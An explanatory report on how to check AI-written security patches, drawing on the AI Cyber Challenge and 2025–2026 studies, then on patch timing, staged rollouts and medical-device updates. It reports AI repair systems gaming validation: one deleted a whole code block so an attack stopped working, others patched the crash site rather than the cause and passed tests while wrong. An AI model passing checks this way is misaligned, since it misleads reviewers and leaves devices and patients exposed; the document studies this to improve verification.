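DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. The seven finalists built very different systems, but *SoK* found that they all wrote patches in roughly the same way:

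1. The system runs the program on an attack input, a file or message known to trigger the flaw. A tool called a sanitizer stops the program when it misuses memory and reports where this happened.
2. An AI model reads the report, searches the code and works out the likely cause.
3. The model proposes a change, usually a small one. In *The History Is the Detector*, the median patch added or removed eight lines.
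4. The system rebuilds the program.
5. It runs the attack input again to see whether the flaw still triggers.
6. It runs the project's test suite to look for regressions. (One finalist skipped this step.)
7. If anything fails, the model sees the error and tries again.

After each attempt, *ContraFix* (2026) restores a clean copy of the code and gives the model the exact change that failed, along with the error message. It retries until a patch passes every check or the budget runs out.

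A weakness of this method is that it uses the same attack input to guide the patch and then to test it. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, tested how much this matters on 101 known flaws. Once a patch had blocked the original attack, a second AI agent tried to attack the patched program through the same flaw, and it succeeded in 41% of runs.

### A length check that passes its tests

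Suppose a bedside monitor receives messages containing a patient's name and copies each name into a space that holds 64 bytes. An unaccented English letter takes one byte. An attacker sends a name of 200 letters, and the extra letters overwrite whatever is next in memory, which crashes the monitor. An AI system that has only this attack input and a test suite of short English names could produce any of these patches:

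| Patch | What still goes wrong | Test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Reject names over 100 bytes | A name of 80 letters still overflows | Fuzzing that varies the length of the attack input |
| Reject names over 64 letters | A name of 40 Greek letters takes 80 bytes and overflows | Fuzzing that includes other alphabets |
| Reject names over 30 bytes | A patient with a 35-letter name disappears from the screen | Comparing the old and new versions on ordinary names |
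| Cut names off at 64 bytes | Two patients with similar long names may look identical | Review by someone who knows how nurses use the screen |
| Reject names over 64 bytes | Nothing here, but another part of the program may copy the name without a check | Sending the attack by every route into the program |

All five patches block the 200-letter attack and pass the existing tests. Even with the last one, someone still has to decide what the monitor should show when it rejects a name.

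*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which an incorrect patch passed the existing tests. PHP's range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed on some mixtures of numbers and text, such as the number 9.9 and the text "0". PHP's developers corrected the faulty condition, so the function now counts down from 9.9 to 0.9. An AI-written patch instead added a check that rejected any endpoint that was not text. Both patches stopped the crash and passed the existing tests, but the AI's patch could not pass a new test in which the developers had listed the ten numbers the function should return.

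People also make the opposite mistake and write a check that is too narrow. In 2016 the developers of Plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archive files, fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder. Their fix checked that each file's path began with the folder's path. But if the folder was called "target", a path into a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" also passed the check. According to Iranmanesh and colleagues, the developers closed this gap more than nine years later.

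### What each kind of evidence leaves open

The weakest evidence that a patch is correct is that the program still compiles. This confirms little more than that the code follows the rules of its programming language. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI systems on 213 flaws. One system responded to an overflow in a network analysis tool by deleting the whole block of code that read details of encrypted connections. The program compiled, and the attack no longer worked because the feature was gone.

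If the attack input no longer works, that is better evidence that the patch is correct, provided the test really ran. Iranmanesh and colleagues count a timeout or failed build as inconclusive, because a broken test setup can look like a blocked attack. Even a sound test covers only one input. AI systems also tend to add a check where the program crashed, which may be far from the cause. Shen and colleagues examined an earlier set of flaws, 92 of which developers had fixed outside the functions named in the crash report. OpenAI's Codex still changed one of the named functions in 64% of those 92 cases.

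One of the flaws was in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a command has 15 or more inputs, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes didn't, and a later part of the program crashed when it looked for the list. The AI's patch made that later part check for a list first, but a similar command still crashed by another route. When one of the unpacked inputs was itself a list, the program accepted it and calculated a wrong answer without warning.

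Passing the existing test suite shows that the patch preserved the behavior the developers had thought to test. They wrote those tests before anyone knew about the flaw, so the code around it may have few tests or none. The software that runs the tests or reads their results can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of two overlapping sets of coding tasks. Correcting only the program that read the test results changed the verdict on 64 patches in one set and 79 in the other.

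Fuzzing can find attacks that no one has written down. Shen and colleagues ran two kinds of fuzzing for ten minutes each on every flaw. Fuzzing that varied the known attack found a median of 33 further attack inputs per flaw, while general fuzzing found four. But fuzzing mostly detects crashes, so it would not detect that a monitor showed the wrong name. If fuzzing finds no attacks, the patch may have closed the flaw, or the search may have been too short.

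Running the old and new versions on the same normal inputs and comparing the results makes wrong answers easier to catch. But a correct patch sometimes has to change the results. The unpatched mruby already gave wrong answers to some harmless commands, so a patch that agreed with it on every one would preserve a fault. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each AI patch with a fix they had checked by hand, but nobody has such a fix when a flaw is new. A difference may also be hard to interpret. In one study that Wu and colleagues summarise, researchers inspected 77 patches whose behaviour differed from the official fix. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right, and could not decide about the other 51.

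Someone then has to judge what the program ought to do. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable, but too laborious for the current backlog of flaws. In *SoK*, one AI tool produced 57 patches that passed every automated check, for about $222 in model fees, and checking its work by hand took a person-week.

Experts also disagree about whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Five developers assessed each patch, and all five agreed on only 118 (62%). The developers had not worked on the programs, so the original maintainers might have agreed more often.

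Being told who wrote a patch can also influence reviewers. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, 111 students and 14 professionals chose between pairs of patches, all written by AI. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch in each pair. Most ignored this, but there were signs that people tended to switch to the patch they were told a person had written. A hospital's reviewers might do better if they judged the patch before learning who or what wrote it.

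### What a proof covers

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. For the bedside monitor, an engineer might prove that no message makes the program write outside the 64-byte space. That would rule out the patches that let an 80-letter or Greek name overflow it.

But the 30-byte patch satisfies the same property, and so would a patch that rejected every message. The engineer could add a second property, that every name of up to 64 bytes appears on the screen unchanged. This rules out the 30-byte patch but still allows the one that cuts long names off. Someone has to decide what the monitor should do with a long name and add that to the specification, the list of properties the proof must cover. If nobody thinks of it, the proof will be valid, but the monitor may still lead staff to confuse two patients.

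Proofs are most practical for properties that are the same in every program, such as never writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Engineers can state such a property without working out what the program is for. This probably explains why CodeHawk could confirm Contec's fix for its patient monitor. Writing down everything a monitor should do for a patient is much harder.

A proof also relies on assumptions about the software and hardware around the proved code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that came with proofs. The causes included mistakes in the specifications and wrong assumptions about the unproved code that the systems used. A proof about a patch, for example, assumes that the program installed on the device is the one the engineer analysed.

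### Early repair tools and the first DARPA contest

Researchers learned a decade ago that automated repair tools can satisfy tests without fixing the program. GenProg, one of the first such tools, changed a program until its tests passed, and its makers reported repairing 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues rechecked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found correct repairs for only two of the 105. Many of the other patches removed the feature that had failed. Some of the test setups barely checked the program's output. In the PHP setup, according to Wu and colleagues, the patched program helped determine whether its own tests passed.

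In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) repaired small programs using one set of tests and checked the repairs with another. Repairs that passed the first set often failed the second, though a more thorough first set led to better repairs. Patches by novice programmers had the same problem. A hospital can therefore ask a supplier which tests the AI had access to while writing the patch and which ones the supplier held back.

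DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge scored patches partly on their side effects. Fully automatic systems defended their own programs and attacked their rivals'. According to *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), each program's score in a round was the product of three numbers, for availability, security and success in attacking others. A patch that halved a program's availability therefore halved its score, however secure the program had become. One competitor later simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that it would have finished third. The simulation may be wrong, but its result fits a contest in which disruption greatly lowered scores and many programs were never successfully attacked.

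### The AI Cyber Challenge final

DARPA worked with ARPA-H on the AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in open-source programs used in critical infrastructure. In the 2025 final, each team's system worked for about 143 hours without human help, with up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of AI model use.

The systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. In the 2024 semifinal, the rates were 37% and 25%. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams had identified, but it matches the share of all 63; the teams patched 80% of the 54 they identified. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives the same counts out of 70 planted flaws, or 77% found and 61% patched. The slides cover all 53 challenges, while *SoK* leaves out five that did not count towards the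 score, which may explain the different totals.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H reported 18, with patches for 11, and *SoK* later counted 25, with patches for 12. All 11 patches in ARPA-H's report were for Java programs. By then the teams had also found six such flaws in programs written in C, the language of much device software, but had patched none of them.

Writing a patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. Successful tasks also included finding a flaw or correctly assessing a report, so $152 is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, so the 43 patches cost at most about $8,300 each on average. Neither figure includes the cost of building the systems or checking their work.

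A patch scored only if it withstood the attack inputs found by every team and preserved what the program did. *PatchIsland* (2026) adds that the organisers checked submitted patches by hand after the contest. Correct patches earned three to six points, with more for speed, while finding a flaw earned one or two. A team that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost only about 6% of its points there. Such a small penalty encourages experiments in a contest, but no hospital could accept patches under rules that tolerate so many mistakes.

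*SoK* reports that 83.8% of the patches from the winner, Team Atlanta, were accepted as correct, as were 79.2% of those from the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Two other teams had acceptance rates of 31.7% and 23.3%, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on a few challenges. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several attack inputs, fuzz the patched program or ask an AI model to criticise the patch.

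The researchers then gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI tools and had experts review every patch that passed the automated checks. The experts found that 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other tool (46%) were wrong.

ARPA-H presented the results as good news for health care. The contest included two programs that handle medical images, dcm4che and Dicoogle, and a tool for converting health records, but *SoK*'s list of challenges shows no planted flaws in any of the three. The 68% therefore comes entirely from other kinds of software, such as web tools, document readers and network analysers.

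### Stronger tests in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have since rechecked AI patches that had passed the usual tests. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, retested newer AI tools in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*. The table shows each group's result.

| Study | What the patches had already passed | Result of the further check |
|---|---|---|
| *SoK*, Claude Code in 2025 | All automated checks | 38% wrong |
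| Yu and colleagues, three systems | The attack input and existing tests | More than 40% failed the developers' new tests |
| Shen and colleagues, average of 11 systems | The attack input | About 45% failed |
| Shen and colleagues, best system | The attack input | About 39% failed |
| Team Atlanta, best system | All automated checks | About 20% wrong |

The best system in Shen and colleagues' study, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped 97.2% of the original attacks but solved only 59.2% of the tasks under the stronger tests. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw increased the share it solved to only 61.5%. Most failures came from patches that changed what the program did with harmless inputs.

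These percentages do not estimate how often AI patches fail in general. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was far from the crash, which are harder than average. The developers' tests that Yu and colleagues used may reject some sound patches that behave differently from the official one. AI models have been released since these studies, and the rates may already be lower.

Tests can be too strict as well as too weak. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) revised an earlier set of tests because some of them accepted only one way of fixing a flaw. Under the revised tests, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 193 of 230 flaws (84%). The researchers warn that some official, human-written fixes may fail the new tests. In a smaller trial of 20 flaws, giovannigatti (2026) found that five of the security tests had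 rejected valid fixes. Even with those tests corrected, the best model repaired only half the flaws.

The strict tests in Shen and colleagues' study seem to have rejected few correct patches. The researchers inspected all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs and found them all wrong. The tests more often accepted incorrect patches. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed every test still left part of the cause in place.

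Some high scores may also reflect memory, because AI models learn from public code that includes old flaws and their fixes. On an earlier set of public flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of the patches from three AI systems closely matched the developers' own. When they moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code, close matches almost disappeared. A manufacturer's private code is more like the altered code, so scores on well-known public flaws may overstate how well an AI would patch it.

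Repeatedly attacking and rewriting a patch seems to make it block more attacks. Iranmanesh and colleagues added every successful new attack to the list that the next patch had to block, and tested the finished patches against other attacks that the system had never seen. Of the attacks that the official fix stopped, patches written in a single pass blocked 78.1%, and those rewritten after repeated attacks blocked 84.7%. For attacks that got past the official fix, the share rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. The patches still missed many attacks, but the method needs only computing time, and a manufacturer could run it overnight.

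The large AI companies have published less about how often their patches are wrong. Google DeepMind's CodeMender uses an AI model to check whether a program still behaves as before, and revises the patch if the model finds a difference. Open-source projects have accepted 72 of its fixes, which is good evidence for those fixes because maintainers know the program and have to maintain the changed code. But an error rate can't be calculated without knowing how many patches reviewers or maintainers rejected.

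In OpenAI's work with the security company Trail of Bits, an AI model set up a testing laboratory in less than a day, which Trail of Bits engineers thought would normally take several weeks. OpenAI still has engineers check the strongest findings. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the AI Cyber Challenge finalists had found 83 more flaws in widely used software, and that DARPA was tracking how they worked with the maintainers.

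At a 20% error rate, the lowest in the table, two of every ten patches that passed all the automated checks would be wrong on average. Some of those errors would be harmless in practice, and a maintainer would catch others. Human-written security fixes are sometimes wrong too, though Li and Paxson's estimates are lower and come from a different kind of study. On present evidence, passing the automated checks is a good reason for an expert to review a patch, but not enough reason to install it on a device attached to a patient.

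### Medical devices without source code or tests

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-source programs that the AI could read, rebuild and test. Shen and colleagues kept only flaws in projects with a working fuzzing setup and a test suite. Many open-source cases do not meet such conditions. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) studied tools that adapt a fix to an older version of the same program, which is often what an old medical device needs. Only 45 of its 634 cases had everything required for a full test, including a program that still built and a working attack. The best tool produced a passing patch in 36 of those 45 (80%).

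A manufacturer that uses AI on its own products is in the best position to benefit. It has the source code, a test suite and written requirements, which could serve as the specification that open-source projects usually lack. But its tests may need a physical device. Testing 20 patches for one flaw, at an hour each on a real pump, would take 20 hours. The contest systems had similar trouble with large programs. One of Team Atlanta's patching tools could fix a flaw in the network analyser Wireshark when run on its own, but in the contest, building Wireshark took most of the tool's 30-minute limit.

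A hospital, or a researcher working without the manufacturer, usually has only the compiled program. DARPA's 2016 contest used compiled programs, but *ATLANTIS* (2025) points out that they were simplified and ran on an artificial computer design. The 2025 contest used real software, with its source code. A hospital would need a reliable patch for a complicated program whose source code it doesn't have, and neither contest tested that.

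Without source code, most of the usual checks become harder. There may be no test suite to run. Fuzzing needs either a spare device or an emulator, which may run only a small part of the device's code. Experts can read compiled code, but slowly. Tools can prove some properties of compiled code, as CodeHawk did, but they can't prove that an infusion pump delivers the right dose.

Medical devices also have flaws that these studies cover poorly. Many of the test flaws make a program crash and leave a report of where it failed. A missing login check or a fixed password causes no crash, so a tester has to define what a successful attack looks like before any tool can confirm that a patch prevents it. Flaws that make a program hang are also difficult. Of the seven Java flaws that no contest finalist and neither of the two simpler tools could patch, four were endless loops, which leave few clues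 about their cause.

A patch can also introduce errors that matter more in medicine than elsewhere. *SoK* describes an AI patch that stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. In a medical image, those colours could hide or imitate a sign of disease, and a test that only checked whether the image opened would not detect them.

Google said in October 2026 that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in hospital software used around the world (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). If finding flaws gets easier while checking the fixes stays hard, hospitals will know about more flaws that they cannot safely repair themselves.

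Comparing old and new versions is the most useful of these checks for a hospital, because it needs no source code. Technicians could patch one of two identical pumps, give both the same instructions, then measure the fluid each delivers and trigger every alarm they can. This comparison would still miss faults that appear only in rare conditions. Manufacturers could help by publishing test inputs and the correct outputs for each device model, so that anyone who changed the software would not have to rely only on their own guesses about how the device should behave.

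## How long to test, and what a staged rollout can detect

However good its tests are, a hospital leaves the flaw open for every day it spends on them, so it has to decide when to stop. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned that decision into a calculation. The risk that a patch will prove faulty falls with time, because other people install it and report problems. The risk of a break-in rises, because attack tools spread. An operator should therefore patch on the first day when:

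(chance the patch fails × cost of recovering from it) + cost of installing it ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of recovering from one

To estimate the left-hand side, the researchers examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in CVE, a public list of known flaws. Twenty-four had no patch. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 (18%) of the patches for the other 112. Half of those 20 patches went at least 17 days before anyone announced a problem, and one went 500 days. New announcements of problems slowed after about 10 days and again after about 30, so the researchers suggested patching at one of those points.

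A patch could be revised without having broken anything. Adam Shostack, one of the researchers, later wrote on a security mailing list that they had not compared how severe the problems were. A bigger weakness is that the researchers had no good data on the chance of a break-in and left each operator to estimate it. The 10-day and 30-day figures come only from the record of bad patches and would have been the same if attackers had been twice as fast.

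The method also relies on other people installing patches first, and the researchers concede in a footnote that it would work much less well if everyone delayed. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) describes how administrators still depend on one another in this way, looking online for other people's experiences before deciding which patches to delay.

That paper also repeats the assumption that attackers rarely use a flaw when its patch first comes out. That assumption is no longer safe for the flaws attackers exploit, since CrowdSec found that attackers used more than a third of them within a day of publication. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), which models the race between attackers and defenders, found that installing patches five times faster protected more systems than writing them faster.

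### A simple model of the wait

The model below is an illustration, with invented numbers. A hospital tests a patch for T days and then installs it everywhere:

Expected loss = A(1 − e^(−aT)) + P·q·e^(−bT)

A is the loss from an attack and a is the daily rate at which attacks arrive, so the first term grows as the hospital waits. P is the loss from a bad patch, q is the chance that an untested patch is bad, and b is the rate at which testing finds faults. The second term shrinks as testing goes on. When b is greater than a, the loss is lowest at:

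T = ln(bqP / (aA)) / (b − a)

Testing initially removes expected damage at a rate of bqP a day and adds attack risk at a rate of aA a day. If bqP is no greater than aA, the best waiting time is zero.

Suppose 2% of untested patches are bad (q = 0.02) and testing finds about 39% of the remaining faults each day (b = 0.5). The best wait then depends on the attack rate and on how a bad patch compares with an attack:

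| Daily attack rate | Bad patch does a tenth of the harm | Equal harm | Bad patch does five times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.6 days | 9.2 days | 12.4 days |
| 0.1% | 0 | 4.6 days | 7.8 days |
| 0.5% | 0 | 1.4 days | 4.7 days |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 1.9 days |

The earlier estimate was that attackers exploit about nine of every 1,000 new flaws in the first week, or 0.13% a day. A rate of 0.1% a day is therefore roughly right for an ordinary flaw if we pessimistically assume that every attack reaches this hospital. The left-hand column might describe an office laptop, and the right-hand column might describe a bedside device that staff cannot easily replace.

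The exact number of days matters less than the table suggests. With equal harm and a 0.1% attack rate, the expected loss is 2% of A with no testing, 0.66% after 4.6 days of testing and 0.76% after a week. But after 30 days it is about 3%, which is worse than not testing. At a 2% attack rate, testing for 4.6 days more than quadruples the expected loss compared with installing immediately.

The model gives a different result when a hospital waits for news of faults instead of testing. If faults come to light as slowly as they did in Beattie's data, where half were still hidden after 17.5 days, b is about 0.04, and the best wait is zero at an attack rate of 0.1% and with equal harm. A hospital with no test bench would then do better to patch immediately than to wait for reports of faults from elsewhere, although news of a bad patch probably travels faster now than it did in 2001.

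If the attack can be blocked, the best wait before patching is longer. A filter that stops nine in ten attacks would cut a 2% attack rate to 0.2%, and the best wait in the equal-harm case would rise from zero to 3.2 days.

### What the model leaves out

The attack rate can jump in an afternoon if someone publishes working attack code, so a hospital that has planned five days of testing needs to be able to abandon the plan on day two. Attackers may also adapt to defenders' patching rules, and *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) treats patching as a game in which they do. For example, if every hospital waited a week to patch, criminals would have a reason to concentrate their attacks in that week.

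Patches also arrive in bundles. In July 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows disk encryption that an attacker could use only with physical access to the computer, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The same monthly release fixed a flaw in a Windows login service. The two flaws might justify different waits before installation, but a server that gets both fixes in one update can have only one wait, usually the one suited to the more urgent flaw.

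Putting all harm on one scale is another simplification. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams built a later model of patch timing with separate values for confidentiality and availability, and they note that practical use would need more detail about how critical each system is. A hospital would have to decide how many leaked records are as bad as an hour without heart monitors, and that judgment would affect how long it waits to patch more than the mathematics would.

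The model's most serious omission is that one bad patch can hit many hospitals at once. Suppose each of ten hospitals in a region has a 1% chance of being out of action on a given day. If the causes are separate break-ins, all ten will almost never fail together, but if the cause is one update that they all install overnight, they fail together one time in 100. The average number of closed hospitals is the same, so the two cases are equal in the model, but when all ten close together, ambulances have nowhere to go. Attacks can also spread across hospitals, as WannaCry did, so the difference is one of degree. Hospitals that back each other up could reduce the risk of closing together by agreeing not to install the same patch on the same night.

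### How a staged rollout works

A staged rollout continues the test on machines in real use, patching them one group at a time. Engineers often call the groups rings and the small first group the canary. Software monitors each newly patched group's health signals, such as crashes and error messages, for a set waiting time. It then either lets the rollout continue or halts it and starts a rollback. *Safe Velocity* (2020), a study of hundreds of rollouts at Microsoft Office, explains how engineers choose the waiting time, signals and pass mark for each group.

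*Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence on what early groups catch. The paper is named after the system that monitors rollouts in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A change goes through test, canary and pilot groups, then to a lightly used region and a busier one. It then goes to one half of Azure's paired regions before the other half, an order that neighbouring hospitals could copy.

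Gandalf has to decide whether a fault comes from the change or would have happened anyway:

1. It forecasts the normal number of each kind of fault from the previous 30 days and flags any count more than four standard deviations away.
2. It looks for the change responsible. A fault counts as evidence against changes that the machine received beforehand, especially in the last hour, and in favour of those it received afterwards.
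3. It checks whether the faults are concentrated on machines that received the suspect change.
4. It estimates how many machines and customers the fault affects, and stops the rollout if the effect is large enough.

During 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on Azure's machines. It stopped 99.2% of the rollouts it flagged as bad before they reached production, and none of the rollouts it let through caused a major outage. About one alarm in 13 was false. For updates to the services that manage those machines, it caught 37 of 39 real problems and raised two false alarms. That is a detection rate of about 95%, although Li and colleagues report 99.8%.

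These are Microsoft's figures for its own system, and few hospitals have a month of fault records for every machine. Gandalf mostly monitors for crashes, errors and lost performance. An infusion pump that delivers the wrong dose may produce none of these, so a hospital would need other signals, such as measured doses, missed alarms and calls from nurses.

People may also dispute a halt. When Gandalf flagged an update during one Azure rollout, the team responsible insisted that the update had not caused the faults, and the release manager asked to bypass the halt. Gandalf flagged the update again at the next stage, and the team then investigated and found that the update was at fault. But a false alarm that halts a security patch leaves every machine still waiting for it open to attack. When Azure had to fix the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws quickly, its engineers accepted more false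 alarms to miss fewer faults, and they had enough staff to investigate every alarm.

### Who should go first

The obvious first group to receive a patch is the one where a failure would do the least harm. When Cloudflare updates the system that runs its customers' programs, it now starts with customers on its free plan, according to *Code Orange*, its account of changes made after two outages in late 2025. A hospital might start with its finance and personnel departments.

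A rollout in the finance office reveals little about how a patch will affect computers in intensive care. The antivirus scan that interrupted a heart procedure in 2016 would have gone unnoticed on a computer with no clinical software. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, told CRN that deployment rings help to prevent "false assumptions" about location and hardware. They can do this only if the early groups are varied, so a hospital's first group should include at least one spare computer of each type used in clinical care, connected to simulated equipment.

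Starting with the least important machines can also leave the most exposed ones until last. An attacker needs only one unpatched gateway to get in, even if 90% of the other machines are patched. This is why *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends setting a target time for patching 100% of affected machines. If a hospital has two gateways that share the work, staff can patch one on the first day and keep the other unpatched for a few hours as a fallback.

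### Why twelve pumps reveal so little

If a hospital patches its twelve infusion pumps and none of them fails, the patch may still have a high failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for estimating how high such a rate could be. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the highest rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n. For twelve pumps, that is about 25%.

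If each machine fails independently with probability p, the chance that none of n machines fails is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate, which is roughly 3/n when n is more than about 30. If 300 machines are patched and none fails, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. With 12 machines and no failures, the exact formula gives a limit of 22%.

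A small canary group protects well against the worst failures but poorly against uncommon ones. If a patch stops every machine, as CrowdStrike's file did on the Windows computers that loaded it, the failure will appear on the first one. But if a patch breaks one pump in 100, by the same arithmetic a group of twelve will have no failures 89% of the time.

Hospitals can reach 300 pumps by pooling results. Twenty-five hospitals with twelve pumps each are enough if the pumps fail independently, but they may not. If the patch conflicts with a hospital's wireless network, all twelve of its pumps will fail together, so the hospital counts as one observation. Even if all 25 hospitals have no trouble, such a conflict could still exist at up to 11% of sites. It would be better for 150 hospitals to patch two pumps each. The total is still 300, but the limit for conflicts with local equipment falls to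 2%, and each hospital puts only two pumps at risk.

Pooling results works only if hospitals report successes as well as failures. Administrators' online discussions can show that a patch has broken something, but ten complaints could come from 50 installations or 50,000. Someone, ideally the manufacturer, would have to record how many devices received the patch and how long staff watched them.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that analysts should combine a small sample with what they already know, because a deliberately cautious limit can lead to bad decisions. If earlier updates to the same pump failed once in 1,000 installations, a hospital that treats those as equivalent to the new update would estimate a failure rate of about one in 1,012 after its own twelve successes. That is far below the cautious upper limit of 22% based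 on the twelve successes alone. But the twelve pumps add almost nothing to the estimate, which depends on the new update resembling the old ones. CrowdStrike's customers had good reason to expect that resemblance until a faulty update crashed their computers in July 2024.

### Faults that appear after the waiting time

Even a large test group can miss faults if the test is too short. Li and colleagues found that most catastrophic faults in Azure appeared within an hour of a change, but others took much longer. One update to Azure's network software missed a version of the hardware, leaving old firmware running with a new driver, and machines crashed 24 to 72 hours later. Gandalf, Azure's system for monitoring rollouts, therefore keeps checking for 30 days and can stop a rollout at any point. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) calls such faults "slow burns", visible only after hours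 of accumulated traffic.

Some faults appear only after a particular event, not after a set amount of time. The fault behind November's Microsoft 365 outage appeared only under heavy traffic and stayed hidden for more than three months. In a hospital, the trigger might be the monthly backup or a power cut that restarts every device at once. Staff can test for some of these faults sooner by running the backup early or deliberately restarting the first group of patched devices, instead of waiting a month.

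Azure Front Door, which directs traffic to Microsoft's services and many customers' websites, failed on 29 October 2025 despite a staged rollout. Changes to its settings produced faulty data, but the damage appeared only after a delay. Microsoft reported that every health check passed and the data spread worldwide. The faulty data also replaced the "last known good" copy that engineers would normally have used for rollback. The disruption lasted nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ (2025). In an earlier failure of the same service, the protection system blocked a bad change, but a manual override let it through.

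A hospital can avoid the problem with the saved copy by keeping the old version until well after the waiting time ends and storing it where the update system cannot overwrite it.

### What suppliers changed after 2024

According to TechTarget, a CrowdStrike executive testified that before its July 2024 failure the company sent out 10 to 12 content updates a day, each to all customers at once. In its *PIR Executive Summary* (2024), CrowdStrike promised to send updates to a small canary group first, then release them in stages with closer monitoring. Updates now go to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to customers who have chosen early access, and then to everyone else.

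CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reported further changes. Customers can set separate schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or lock a machine to one version of the content. The program can also detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode automatically. The switch to safe mode addresses the most expensive part of the 2024 failure, when technicians had to visit computers one by one.

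These options suit a hospital well, but each has a drawback. A ventilator's control computer that is locked to old content will avoid a bad update but won't receive the rules for detecting new attacks. If most hospitals choose the later schedule, fewer will be in the early group, and a fault that occurs only with clinical software may reach them all on the same day.

Security vendors in Microsoft's partner programme must release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). For its own patches, Microsoft offers a service called Autopatch, which installs them in stages and uses reliability signals to contain problems. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) also describes Known Issue Rollback, which reverses one faulty change and leaves the rest of an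 update in place. Uninstalling an update reopens every flaw it had closed, whereas reversing one change reopens a flaw only if that change was the security fix itself.

Microsoft publishes optional previews two weeks before each monthly update so that customers can test them. The previews contain new features and quality improvements but no security fixes, so a hospital can use them to find some compatibility problems early but not to test the security patches.

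Microsoft still generally advises installing security updates as soon as possible, and its defaults are moving that way. With the May 2026 update, Autopatch began installing no-restart patches by default, according to Microsoft's *Windows message center* (2026). But a short wait sometimes helps. After its update of 13 January 2026 caused problems with certain applications, Microsoft issued a replacement and told affected customers who had not installed the original to install the replacement instead. Those customers avoided the fault without doing any testing.

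Neither company's account gives the number of faults that early groups have caught since the changes, so Azure's figures from 2018 remain the best evidence. A staged rollout can fail to help when a related change bypasses it, as happened at Cloudflare on 5 December 2025. The company was gradually raising its filters' size limit to guard against a newly disclosed flaw. To allow the increase, engineers switched off an internal testing tool through a separate system that reached every server within seconds. This exposed an old programming error and affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles for 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes in stages, with automatic rollback. Hospitals should look for similar routes that bypass staging, such as a supplier's remote access or a settings server that can change every pump at once.

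### When there is no way back

Some changes cannot be undone. A patched records system may store data in a form the old version cannot read, and some devices block older software to stop attackers from reinstalling a vulnerable version. An update that fails halfway can also leave a device unable to start.

The 2017 update for St. Jude's pacemakers shows how doctors handled such a risk. The FDA published failure rates from earlier updates, as quoted in The Register's *Pacemaker patch passes probe by Food and Drug Administration* (2017). The third column applies these rates to all 465,000 devices.

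| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Device returns to its old software after an incomplete update | 0.161% | 749 |
| Device loses its settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Device stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

The most common malfunction was safe because the pacemaker went back to software that worked. RAPS reported that the update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The manufacturer advised that patients who depended on their pacemakers should have the update only where staff had temporary pacing equipment and a replacement pacemaker ready.

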